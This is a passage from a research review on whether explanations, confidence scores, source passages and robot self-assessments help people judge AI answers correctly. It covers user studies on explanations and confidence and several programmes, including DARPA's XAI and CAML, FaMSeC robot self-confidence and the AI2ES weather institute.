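| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

False trust depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on how people judge its answers. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust in the group that read a one-sided argument would have been 8% instead of 43.9%. We can therefore compare the figures only between groups that saw the same share of wrong answers, as these did.

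Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. But in their own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They suggest in a footnote that this group lacked the knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. The other groups had the same background, however, so if they did better, their explanations must have helped.

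The results for the reasoning trace fit the persuasion hypothesis particularly badly. People who saw the trace accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, but accepted wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, by 13.6 points for right answers but only 3.8 for wrong ones.

These findings are uncertain because the groups were small. The paper reports no significance test for false trust, and its other tests compare each group only with the one that saw arguments for and against, so none of them tests the claim comparing explanations with no explanation. Two of the tests on people's judgements were significant. People who saw both sides made more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided argument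 (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons made on each outcome. A simpler analysis in the same appendix puts the gain in correct judgements between −2.6 and +17.0 points, a range that includes zero.

Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if these were all independent, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it were about 20 points or more. The largest difference was 11 points. The study therefore gives weak evidence that arguments on both sides help people, and no good evidence that any of the explanations made people more gullible than a bare answer did.

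The effect of explanations may also depend on what participants already knew. On problems they said they could not solve, people who saw only the answer judged it correctly 46.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those who read a one-sided argument and 57% to 59% for the other three groups. On problems they said they could solve immediately, the answer-only group did best, at 80.0%, compared with 61.5% for people who saw arguments for and against. An explanation may distract someone who could have worked out the answer. However, Palod and colleagues did not test these differences, and participants rated their own knowledge.

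### An explanation or a probability

If explanations mainly persuade, a plain confidence figure might be safer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with confidence figures in experiments on visual puzzles and LSAT logic questions.

In a preliminary study of 27 people, explanations of a model's answers to visual puzzles made people more confident but not more accurate. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight options for filling it. Participants chose an option, saw the model's answer, and then saw an explanation of it, and they could change their choice after seeing each. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence in their own choice hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point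 scale after the explanation.

In their two main experiments, Cohen and colleagues put 20 people in each group and gave everyone ten questions, six of which the model had answered correctly. They measured how often people agreed with the model when it was right, and how often people recovered when it was wrong. To recover, people had to reject the model's answer and choose the right one, which is harder than just noticing a mistake.

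| Task and what people saw with the answer | Agreed when the model was right | Recovered when the model was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law test: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law test: written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law test: explanation based on an expert guide | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
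| Law test: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people recovered more than twice as often with probabilities as with explanations. An early version of the paper presented this as part of a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people trust a model more without making them more accurate. The revised version drops the term and stresses that recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = 0.055). But with 20 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the four kinds of support were equally good.

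The main problem is that the groups saw different models, which a larger sample would not have fixed. One group saw answers and explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other saw answers and probabilities from DCNet, an image network. Each group also had its own set of ten puzzles. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The probabilities could also have pointed people towards the right answer by showing which option the model ranked second. People without a model solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so they would have needed such a hint.

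The law-test experiment is a fairer comparison, because every group saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and any explanations or probabilities also came from ChatGPT-5, except in the group that read expert explanations. People who read the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and they were the only group to score higher than the model's own 60%. Persuasion can't account for that, because someone who accepted every answer would have scored exactly 60%.

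How much of the gain came from catching mistakes is less certain. The paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and for accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery is statistically significant. People who read the explanations also left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

ChatGPT-5's explanations may have worked for two reasons, neither of which has been tested. First, Cohen and colleagues asked it for a sentence or two on each of the four options and how it related to the argument, and showed participants the result unedited. Participants could therefore read about the right option even when the model chose the wrong one. This is closer to Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against than to a defence of a single answer. Second, according to the early version of Cohen and colleagues' paper, words suit a verbal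 task, whereas a reader has to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes.

The probabilities were of little use on the law test because ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether that answer was right or wrong. People who saw the probabilities were no more accurate than people who saw only the answer. DCNet's probabilities varied more and tracked its accuracy better. Because the confidence figures differed in quality, the two tasks don't show whether explanations are better or worse than confidence figures in general.

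Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a program had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its first choice led its second by more than 10 percentage points, and had otherwise kept the participant's answer. The gain came mostly from right answers that participants had rejected and the program would have accepted. This is a calculation from 20 people's existing answers, not a new experiment, but it suggests that they did not make full use of the useful probabilities they were shown.

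### Letting the reader check

In the exam and puzzle studies, people had little besides the model's words to judge by. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which answers could be checked against the source articles. An AI system had extracted facts from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of the facts with plausible false ones, and 162 people judged 15 facts each. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search had ranked as most relevant, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

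| Supporting material | Time per fact | Right facts accepted | Wrong facts caught | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 91% | 74% | 11% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 84% | 81% | 9% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 98% | 40% | 21% |

The last three columns are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates reported by Irons and colleagues. People with the explanation were fastest and accepted nearly everything. They caught half as many wrong facts as people with the paragraphs, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

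This barely showed in overall accuracy, which was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. These differences were not significant. Accepting nearly everything gives high accuracy when 70% of the facts are right. If half the facts had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 82% with the paragraphs and 69% with the explanation.

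This is the strongest evidence for the persuasion hypothesis, but the experiment made the explanations unusually persuasive. The prompt told the language model to justify every fact, including the false ones, though it sometimes objected anyway. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so they had good reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent check. The study shows how much harm such a defence can do, but an honest second opinion might have had a different effect.

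People who saw the paragraphs rejected more correct facts than people with the full article, perhaps because the search had missed the relevant passage. The groups differed in acceptance mainly on facts that summarised several parts of an article, for which three paragraphs may not be enough. On those facts, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation.

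Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment had a similar result. When the model was wrong, its reasoning and verdict misled people, but quotations from search results did not. In both experiments, people did better with material that left the judgement to them.

Systems can link to their sources, but people may not open the links. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites a question-answering experiment in which listing sources reduced overreliance, although people clicked on any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. The links may have helped partly by looking credible, which would be another form of persuasion. That would help only if the sources were good, and the researchers had vetted the ones in this experiment.

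In their own experiment, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with a model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage and two documents of evidence that participants could click to open. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, such as a conflict between the two documents. Participants then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

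People in every group named the documents as their most useful source, whether the model was right or wrong. Those who read an explanation used the documents less, although they went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. The more people trusted the system, the more they tended to use its explanations instead of the documents. Explanations can therefore replace checking, especially for people who trust the system most. Since everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

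### Explanations that match the computation

An explanation can be easy to check without being true of the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between faithful explanations, which reflect what the model computed, plausible ones, which seem coherent to readers, and useful ones, which help readers reach their goal. Sun argues that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task. The user study in Sun's thesis is the one Warren, Shklovski and colleagues published, so it isn't separate evidence.

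People are poor judges of faithfulness. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which another model had written afterwards without access to the first model's computation. They said yes for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, the only text that came from the process that produced the answer. Even a trace may not be faithful, because researchers have found that its steps do not always match what determined the answer.

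Participants also accepted more answers when they found the trace helpful (86.7%, against 35.6% when they did not), but they judged fewer of them correctly (55.8%, against 66.7%). They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

Predicting what a model will do next is a more demanding test of understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. With the explanations, people were much more confident in their predictions (4.38 on a five-point scale, up from 3.21) but only slightly more accurate (63.4%, up from 61.4%).

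Explanations of a model's uncertainty face the same difficulty. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a global explanation, which describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The explanation was a map of handwritten digits that marked which ones a classifier was uncertain about and showed a few of the digits as examples. Of the 196 participants, 96 saw only accuracy figures and 100 also saw maps for two classifiers with the same stated accuracy. Those who saw the maps trusted the classifier with less uncertainty significantly more.

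The researchers count this as trust calibration, but people could have reached the same preference in two ways. When asked, 36 said they had looked at how many digits were uncertain, and 29 said they had looked at whether the uncertain examples were actually hard to read. Only the second approach tests whether the uncertainty makes sense. The first would lead people to prefer any overconfident classifier, because such a classifier marks few digits as uncertain. Both seem to have led people to the same classifier here, so the experiment can't show which one produced the preference. The maps did not make people more satisfied than the figures alone, and Newen and colleagues did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

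There is little evidence yet that an explanation helps people catch mistakes just because it is faithful to the model. The boxes that Djoumessi and colleagues showed to ophthalmologists came directly from the scores that determined the model's answer, but they did not significantly change the doctors' accuracy on the images the model got wrong. A faithful explanation is useful when the reader knows enough to see that the model's reason is bad, as the analyst did with the enemy's camouflage. A reader without that knowledge can find the bad reason as convincing as a good one that the model didn't use.

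Of the factors that may affect whether an explanation helps people catch errors, the reader's ability to check it has the best support so far, because Irons and colleagues and Jain and colleagues found similar effects on different material. Including counter-evidence is promising, but the evidence for it comes from small groups in Palod and colleagues' study and from an interpretation of the law-test prompt.

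### Separating the causes

The existing experiments changed too many things at once. An explanation that people could check was often also shorter, more neutral or written by a different system. A better experiment would keep the model, the questions and the wrong answers the same for everyone and vary only the accompanying text. One group would see only the answer, and another would also see a well-calibrated confidence figure. The remaining groups would see the answer with a one-sided argument, with arguments for and against, or with passages from a source and no argument.

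A further group should see a text of the same length that only restates the question in expert-sounding language. If this text also led people to accept more wrong answers, explanations would be persuasive regardless of their content. This is plausible, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's trust without improving their judgement. Half of each group should have enough time to look things up. If the passages led only those people to accept fewer wrong answers, the benefit would come from checking rather than from the appearance of a source.

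To test faithfulness, researchers need mistakes whose cause they know. They could add a suggested answer to some prompts and keep the questions on which the model changes its answer to match. Suppose each participant judges 12 ordinary answers, nine of them right, and 12 that follow a suggestion, three of them right. A faithful explanation would reveal that the model had followed a suggestion, while a merely plausible one would give reasons based on the subject matter. A participant who accepted every answer would judge 12 of the 24 correctly. One who accepted the ordinary answers and rejected the others would judge 18 correctly, but only the faithful explanations would let participants tell the two kinds apart.

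Each participant would see 12 wrong answers. Each group would need to judge about 390 wrong answers in total to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in how often the two groups accept them. That would take 33 people in each group if the judgements were independent, and perhaps twice as many in practice, because judgements by the same person tend to be alike. The researchers should also work out the results for a model that is wrong 5% of the time. People may stop reading explanations closely when mistakes are that rare, and an experiment in which half the answers are wrong would not show this.

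## Whether studying the problems together has paid off

Most of the results so far came from small teams that worked on one or two of the four problems, though governments have also funded larger programmes that combine more of them. The argument for combining them is that specialists can miss how one problem affects another. For example, a researcher may not notice that calibrating a model has changed its explanations, or that improving the explanations has led doctors to accept more wrong answers. The argument against is that progress on a narrow problem is easier to measure. A researcher can compute a new method's calibration error on existing data, but has to recruit people to test a model, an explanation and a display together.

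Four programmes have run long enough to compare. Two came from DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

| Programme | Funder and dates | Problems covered | How the work connected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIS (Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences) | US Army and UK Ministry of Defence, from 2016 | Confidence, explanation, human-system interaction | Universities, companies and military laboratories studied shared coalition scenarios |
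| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA, 2017–2021 | Explanation, interpretability, human-system interaction | Eleven teams built systems, and psychologists helped design the tests |
| Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) | DARPA, announced in 2019, now complete | Confidence, with some explanation | Systems had to predict how well they would perform and which conditions mattered |
| AI2ES, an institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography | US National Science Foundation, from 2020 | All four | AI developers, environmental scientists and risk-communication researchers shared projects |

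DAIS produced the paper by Tomsett and colleagues, which argues for joint work from an invented example. The other three programmes offer more evidence.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA wanted systems that could explain their reasons, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and show users how they would behave in future. The second aim overlaps with communicating confidence, because a user who knows a system's weaknesses knows when to doubt it. But the programme pursued it mainly through explanations. In one of its illustrations, a current system labels a picture "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The illustration of the future system gives a list of features (fur, whiskers and claws) instead of the probability.

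Eleven teams developed models and interfaces for analysts searching large collections of data and for operators of autonomous vehicles. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator, and its framework listed five things to measure: users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on a task, whether they trusted the system appropriately, and whether they could correct its errors. The list did not include the calibration of the model's confidence.

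The planned experiments tested each system with full, partial and no explanations, and compared it with a standard system that couldn't produce explanations. That comparison is important because Gunning and Aha expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. If an explainable model makes more mistakes than the model it replaces, users could understand it better and still make worse decisions.

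In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University describe a series of experiments with people deciding when to let an AI agent play a strategy game for them. Each result changed the question the researchers studied next.

In the first study, 124 people watched an agent choose which of four areas to attack. One group saw a map of what the agent was paying attention to, a second saw bars showing how much of each type of reward it expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each of 14 decisions, then wrote down how they thought the agent worked.

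Only the group that saw both the map and the bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The bars helped more than the map in predicting the agent's next decision, but accuracy varied widely between decisions in every group. People showed no sign of improving with practice. The team concluded that no single form of explanation suited every person and situation.

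The researchers suspected that people struggled to understand the agent because it had no explicit model of the game. They built a second agent that predicted what would happen after each possible move and could display those predictions as a branching tree. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from the 11 who worked with an agent that didn't look ahead. Ten people in the first group and five in the second made at least one such comment. However, the tree gave people more to talk about, and the number of comments doesn't show how many were correct.

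The Oregon State researchers next changed the user's task. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s as a structured discussion of what should have happened, what did happen and why. In their version, a person predicts the next few rounds of the game, watches them, describes what happened, studies the explanation and suggests how the agent should change. In the final experiment, everyone saw the same explanations, but only some people followed this process. Those who did found significantly more of the agent's reasoning flaws, and significantly more of the flaws they reported were real.

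This is good evidence that the way people use an explanation can matter as much as its form. Stopping after the first experiment would have shown only that no explanation was clearly best. But the process takes time, so it suits someone deciding whether to adopt a system better than a doctor with a few seconds for each photograph. The experiment also tested how well people found flaws, not how well they later decided when to use the agent.

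### DARPA's competency programme

CAML dealt with confidence more directly. In announcing it, DARPA (2019) noted that weather and lighting can change how well an autonomous system performs, and that existing systems could not alert their human partners when this happened. CAML was meant to produce systems that could identify which skills they had learned, under what conditions, and where those skills applied.

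*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022), from a project by the defence company BAE Systems, describes a network that estimated the distance to obstacles so that a vehicle could manoeuvre when one was within eight metres. The team generated 80,000 simulated images, including scenes with rain, snow, dusk and darkness, and trained the network on half of them. Another model learned which combinations of conditions affected the network's performance. Further models used those conditions to predict how well the network would do, so that an operator could be warned before relying on it in heavy snow, for example. This resembles the accuracy on similar cases that Behzad and colleagues showed their participants, except that the cases are matched by weather and light instead of age and occupation.

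CAML also drew on the earlier explanation programme, XAI. Charles River Analytics, a contractor in both, had developed a method for XAI that adds or removes a concept to see how this affects a model's output. The company built its competency project, ALPACA, on that method and has used it on a robot that navigates a university campus. In this case, explanation research contributed to work on confidence, although the company gives no figures for how much it helped.

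DARPA required its teams to validate their systems' self-assessments for coverage, correctness, fidelity and reliability, according to *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Coverage is whether the assessment includes everything that affects performance, and correctness is whether it gets the effect of each influence right. Fidelity is the accuracy of the predicted performance, which is close to calibration. Reliability is whether the system then keeps to the level of performance it predicted.

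None of these criteria measures whether a person makes better decisions. XAI had measured people's decisions but not calibration, so neither programme's main list of measures covered both decisions and calibration. DARPA's *CAML* page now describes the programme as complete and lists its aims but no results.

### A robot that reports on itself

The best-tested work associated with CAML is factorised machine self-confidence (FaMSeC), in which a robot assesses several parts of its own decision-making and reports each assessment separately. The developers' standard example is a self-driving truck that has to deliver doughnuts while a motorcycle gang roams the roads.

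| Indicator | What the robot assesses | A reason for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether its plan is likely to give an acceptable result | The gang is between the truck and its destination |
| Solver quality | Whether its plan is as good as one from a slower, trusted planner | The truck had too little time to plan |
| Model quality | Whether its model of the world matches what it observes | The gang moves in ways the model did not predict |
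| User alignment | Whether the programmed task is what the user wants | The user cares about speed, but the program rewards only arrival |
| Past experience | How similar tasks turned out | The gang has started to ambush trucks at certain junctions |

The separate scores are useful because a single low score can have several causes. Israelsen and colleagues show a case in which every simulated delivery ended badly only because the planner had not finished its calculations. From the outcome assessment alone, a user might conclude that the delivery was too dangerous, but with the solver quality score as well, the user could see that the truck needed more time to plan. The scores therefore briefly explain the robot's confidence, but not why it chose a particular road.

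Israelsen and colleagues argue that explainable AI methods usually assume that the agent whose actions they explain can do its task. Their own method assesses whether the agent can do the task, without explaining its actions.

To calculate outcome assessment, the robot simulates the task many times and compares the results with the worst one the user would accept. Suppose $U$ is the average amount by which results exceed that threshold, counting worse results as zero, and $L$ is the average shortfall, counting better results as zero. A simplified version of the score is

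$$\text{outcome assessment} = \frac{U}{U+L}.$$

Suppose the threshold is 0 points. In 80 of 100 simulations the truck arrives and earns 50 points, and in the other 20 the gang catches it and it loses 100 points. Then $U$ = 0.8 × 50 = 40 and $L$ = 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the score is 0.67. If the truck lost only 10 points when caught, $L$ would be 2 and the score would be 0.95. On one published scale, the robot would report "good confidence" in the first case and "very good confidence" in the second, although the truck's chance of arriving is 80% in both.

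The score combines the probability of success with how much each result matters, so, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't itself a probability. This saves the user a calculation if the robot's points reflect what the user stands to lose, but misleads a user who has more to lose. Because the score isn't a probability, researchers can't check the label by counting how often "good confidence" ends in success. They have to test the predictions behind it instead, for example with a Brier score.

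Israelsen and colleagues give full methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality. A separate robot study provided a way to measure model quality. Methods for user alignment and past experience are still largely proposals. The approach also assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly, so a truck that failed to see the gang could report high confidence.

The DARPA grant for competency-aware machine learning (CAML) did not fund the original idea. The framework dates from 2016 and its largest user experiment from 2019, but the University of Colorado Boulder's *Solving AI’s (over)confidence problem* announced only in January 2020 that the university had joined the $3.9 million grant, led by Draper Laboratory. CAML probably supported the later work. Israelsen and colleagues thank DARPA for a contract, and also thank the National Science Foundation, NASA and two aerospace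 companies. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (2022) acknowledges the same contract. Neither acknowledgement names CAML, but the contract number indicates 2020, the year Boulder announced the grant.

### What users did with the robot's reports

In the 2019 experiment, 255 people recruited online decided, for each of 40 deliveries, whether to send the truck or cancel. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and a little if they cancelled. Different groups saw the robot's outcome assessment, its solver quality, both or neither. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) reports that these indicators had a strong positive effect on scores, a weaker one on trust and almost none on decision time. The group that saw both performed significantly better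 than the others.

This is a clearer benefit than most experiments on showing confidence have found, and the task may explain why. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who doubted the model could only replace its answer with their own, which was usually worse. The truck's supervisors could cancel a doubtful delivery for a small penalty, so knowing which deliveries to doubt helped them even if they knew nothing the robot didn't.

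Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave people more control. In the online experiment, 155 participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abandon the task. Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence in reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". These reports came from the outcome assessment for some participants and were random for others.

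Participants failed significantly less often with the real reports than with no report, though the effect was fairly small (Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1). Participants also abandoned more tasks with the real reports, perhaps because the reports included warnings about difficult ones. The statistical test treated 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several, so it overstates how certain the result is. Because the test also left out the random reports, it can't show how much of the benefit came from accurate information and how much from a reminder to be careful.

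Ratings of trust in the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly with the real reports, but neither increase was statistically significant. Ratings rose by at least one standard deviation when the robot drove well instead of making random moves half the time, so people apparently based their trust more on how the robot drove than on what it reported.

People's behaviour followed the reports more closely. They took more control when the robot reported bad or very bad confidence, but Conlon and colleagues found that they tended to do so whether or not the reports were accurate. Fregosi and colleagues later found a similar effect with misleading confidence labels on logic puzzles. A robot that assesses itself inaccurately could therefore do more harm than one that reports nothing.

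A report made before the task can also go out of date. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, gave a robot a quick way to detect when this had happened. At each step, the robot adds up the predicted probabilities of all the positions less likely than the one it observes. Suppose it gave four positions probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If it is at the second, the total is 20%. If it is at the fourth, no position is less likely, so the total is 0%. When the total falls below a threshold, the robot repeats its simulations and updates its confidence.

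In simulation, the quick check took about 0.003 seconds and the full reassessment took 46 seconds. On a real robot, the check's score averaged 0.91 when the robot's model of the area was accurate, 0.60 when its movements were unexpectedly erratic and 0.26 when something blocked its path. In ten demonstrations, the researchers put a cardboard box in front of the robot. It stopped and reported "very bad confidence". After a supervisor steered it around the box, it reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself.

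Conlon, the paper's first author, was the supervisor and knew what the reports meant and when the box would appear. Israelsen and colleagues count this work among their human participant studies, but it shows only that the system runs on a real robot. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a more relevant study, in which 21 people used a live robot while doing other tasks, but gives no results.

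### Weather forecasters and AI2ES

AI2ES is the fullest attempt to study the four problems together. The National Science Foundation chose it after a 2019 call for AI research institutes, in which trustworthy AI was one of six themes. Its main intended users are forecasters and emergency managers, who already work with uncertain predictions, may have only minutes to decide, and find out fairly soon whether a forecast was right. In *AI2ES*, McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI, environmental science and risk communication each supply problems and methods for the others.

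Environmental science changed how the institute approached explanation. For the same prediction, different explanation methods can produce very different maps of which parts of an image mattered. The institute's researchers therefore created artificial climate data for which they knew the correct map, and used these data to find out which methods suited which scientific questions.

They also adapted a type of interpretable network that classifies an image by comparing it with typical examples from its training data. The same weather pattern can have different consequences over different oceans, so their version also learns where each example's features must appear. Computer scientists working only with photographs of animals or household objects might not have needed that change.

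The risk-communication team interviewed forecasters about AI guidance, and McGovern, Gagne and colleagues (2023) report in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* that the model's performance and the ability to see inside it were two critical influences on forecasters' trust. Early studies on hail, types of storm and coastal fog also looked at how forecasters' judgements depended on evidence of past accuracy and on being able to interact with the model's output. This work gives some support to the idea that users want evidence of reliability as well as an explanation. But the interviews recorded what forecasters said they valued, which may not improve their forecasts.

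The team also concluded that trustworthiness is partly a user's judgement about a particular situation. A forecaster with minutes to issue a warning may judge a model differently from one planning for next week, even if the model meets the same technical standard for both. Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues, in *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, draw on a 2022 workshop of 30 researchers, including psychologists, weather scientists and computer scientists. They describe trust as changing continually as people and systems interact, and regard the idea of "calibrating" it as contested. They want researchers to test whether efforts to calibrate trust work. Their challenge from outside computer science is useful because many experiments measure trust once and treat the result as stable.

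The institute's clearest practical result is a simple way to convert almost any network that predicts a number into one that predicts a full probability distribution. Its researchers applied the method to forecasts of a hurricane's strength and path, and McGovern and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US National Hurricane Center was testing it. A trial at a forecasting centre is stronger evidence of usefulness than a result on a standard dataset. But the method is an advance in uncertainty quantification, and a team that never studied explanation or risk communication could have developed it.

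*Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* (McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom, 2024) also describes a model that has clearly changed people's decisions. Sudden cold can leave sea turtles off Texas too sluggish to swim, and most die unless someone rescues them. A neural network predicts these events, so agencies can organise volunteers and barge operators can agree to stop their boats. The first stoppage, in January 2010, followed a forecast made 48 hours ahead. Later forecasts gave up to 120 hours' warning.

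AI2ES was not responsible for that success, because agencies had used the model since the late 2000s, more than a decade before the institute existed. They came to rely on it before it had uncertainty estimates, which the researchers are now adding by using a group of models. These estimates should help with the hardest part of the forecast, predicting when the cold will end. The case offers a rare chance to study how trust develops over many years, and whether experienced users make better decisions once they are shown the model's uncertainty.

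### Teaching explanation and uncertainty together

In June 2022, AI2ES ran a four-day online summer school, and 677 people from 63 countries registered. The lectures covered trust on the first day, explanation and interpretability on the second, data on the third and uncertainty on the fourth. In the afternoons, teams worked on storms, hurricanes or space weather. Each team received a model, data and a description of a fictional user, such as an emergency manager who needed long warning times. The team had to judge whether that user should trust the model, using the explanation and uncertainty methods from the lectures.

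An outside company evaluated the course. Participants reported a statistically significant improvement in their understanding of trustworthy AI, and many named the lectures on explanation and uncertainty as the most useful. The evaluation relied on these self-reports. It did not compare the course with one that taught the subjects separately, or track whether participants later built better systems.

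Experts from all three disciplines had to help plan every lecture and activity, so they could not divide up the days between them. McGovern and colleagues write that preparation took much more time, and a larger team, than they had expected. They also think they could integrate the subjects so closely only because they had already worked together for two years. A three-year grant might therefore end soon after the team it funds has learned to collaborate.

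### What the large programmes added

None of these programmes was compared with similar researchers who received the same money to work separately, so it is unknown whether joint funding caused their successes. Several of those successes had other origins, and work across fields doesn't always require an institute. A small group of aerospace engineers devised the robot's self-assessment before CAML existed. Three researchers, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, showed that calibration changes explanations. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared the effects of confidence and explanation on users in a single paper.

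Separate work also produced many of the tools that joint projects need. Researchers can develop and test temperature scaling and conformal prediction without recruiting users, and others can check the results quickly. Oregon State's first experiment needed 124 participants for two hours each to compare four displays for one simple game. If every new calibration method had to pass such a test, researchers would try far fewer of them.

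The case for large programmes is stronger when a question needs several connected experiments or access to professionals. After an inconclusive result, Oregon State's researchers could try a new agent and then a new way of using its explanations. AI2ES could interview forecasters, build models for them and take a method to a forecasting centre. The Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security in Germany's Ruhr region also brings computer scientists and psychologists together. Its researchers took part in the experiment by Newen and colleagues on maps of uncertain digits.

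A programme can include several problems without anyone studying how they interact. In Oregon State's first experiment, people described the agent best when they had two kinds of explanation together rather than either alone. In the 255-person delivery experiment, people likewise chose deliveries best when they had two kinds of self-assessment together. But neither experiment gave people a confidence estimate together with an explanation of the agent's decision, the combination Tomsett and colleagues had recommended.
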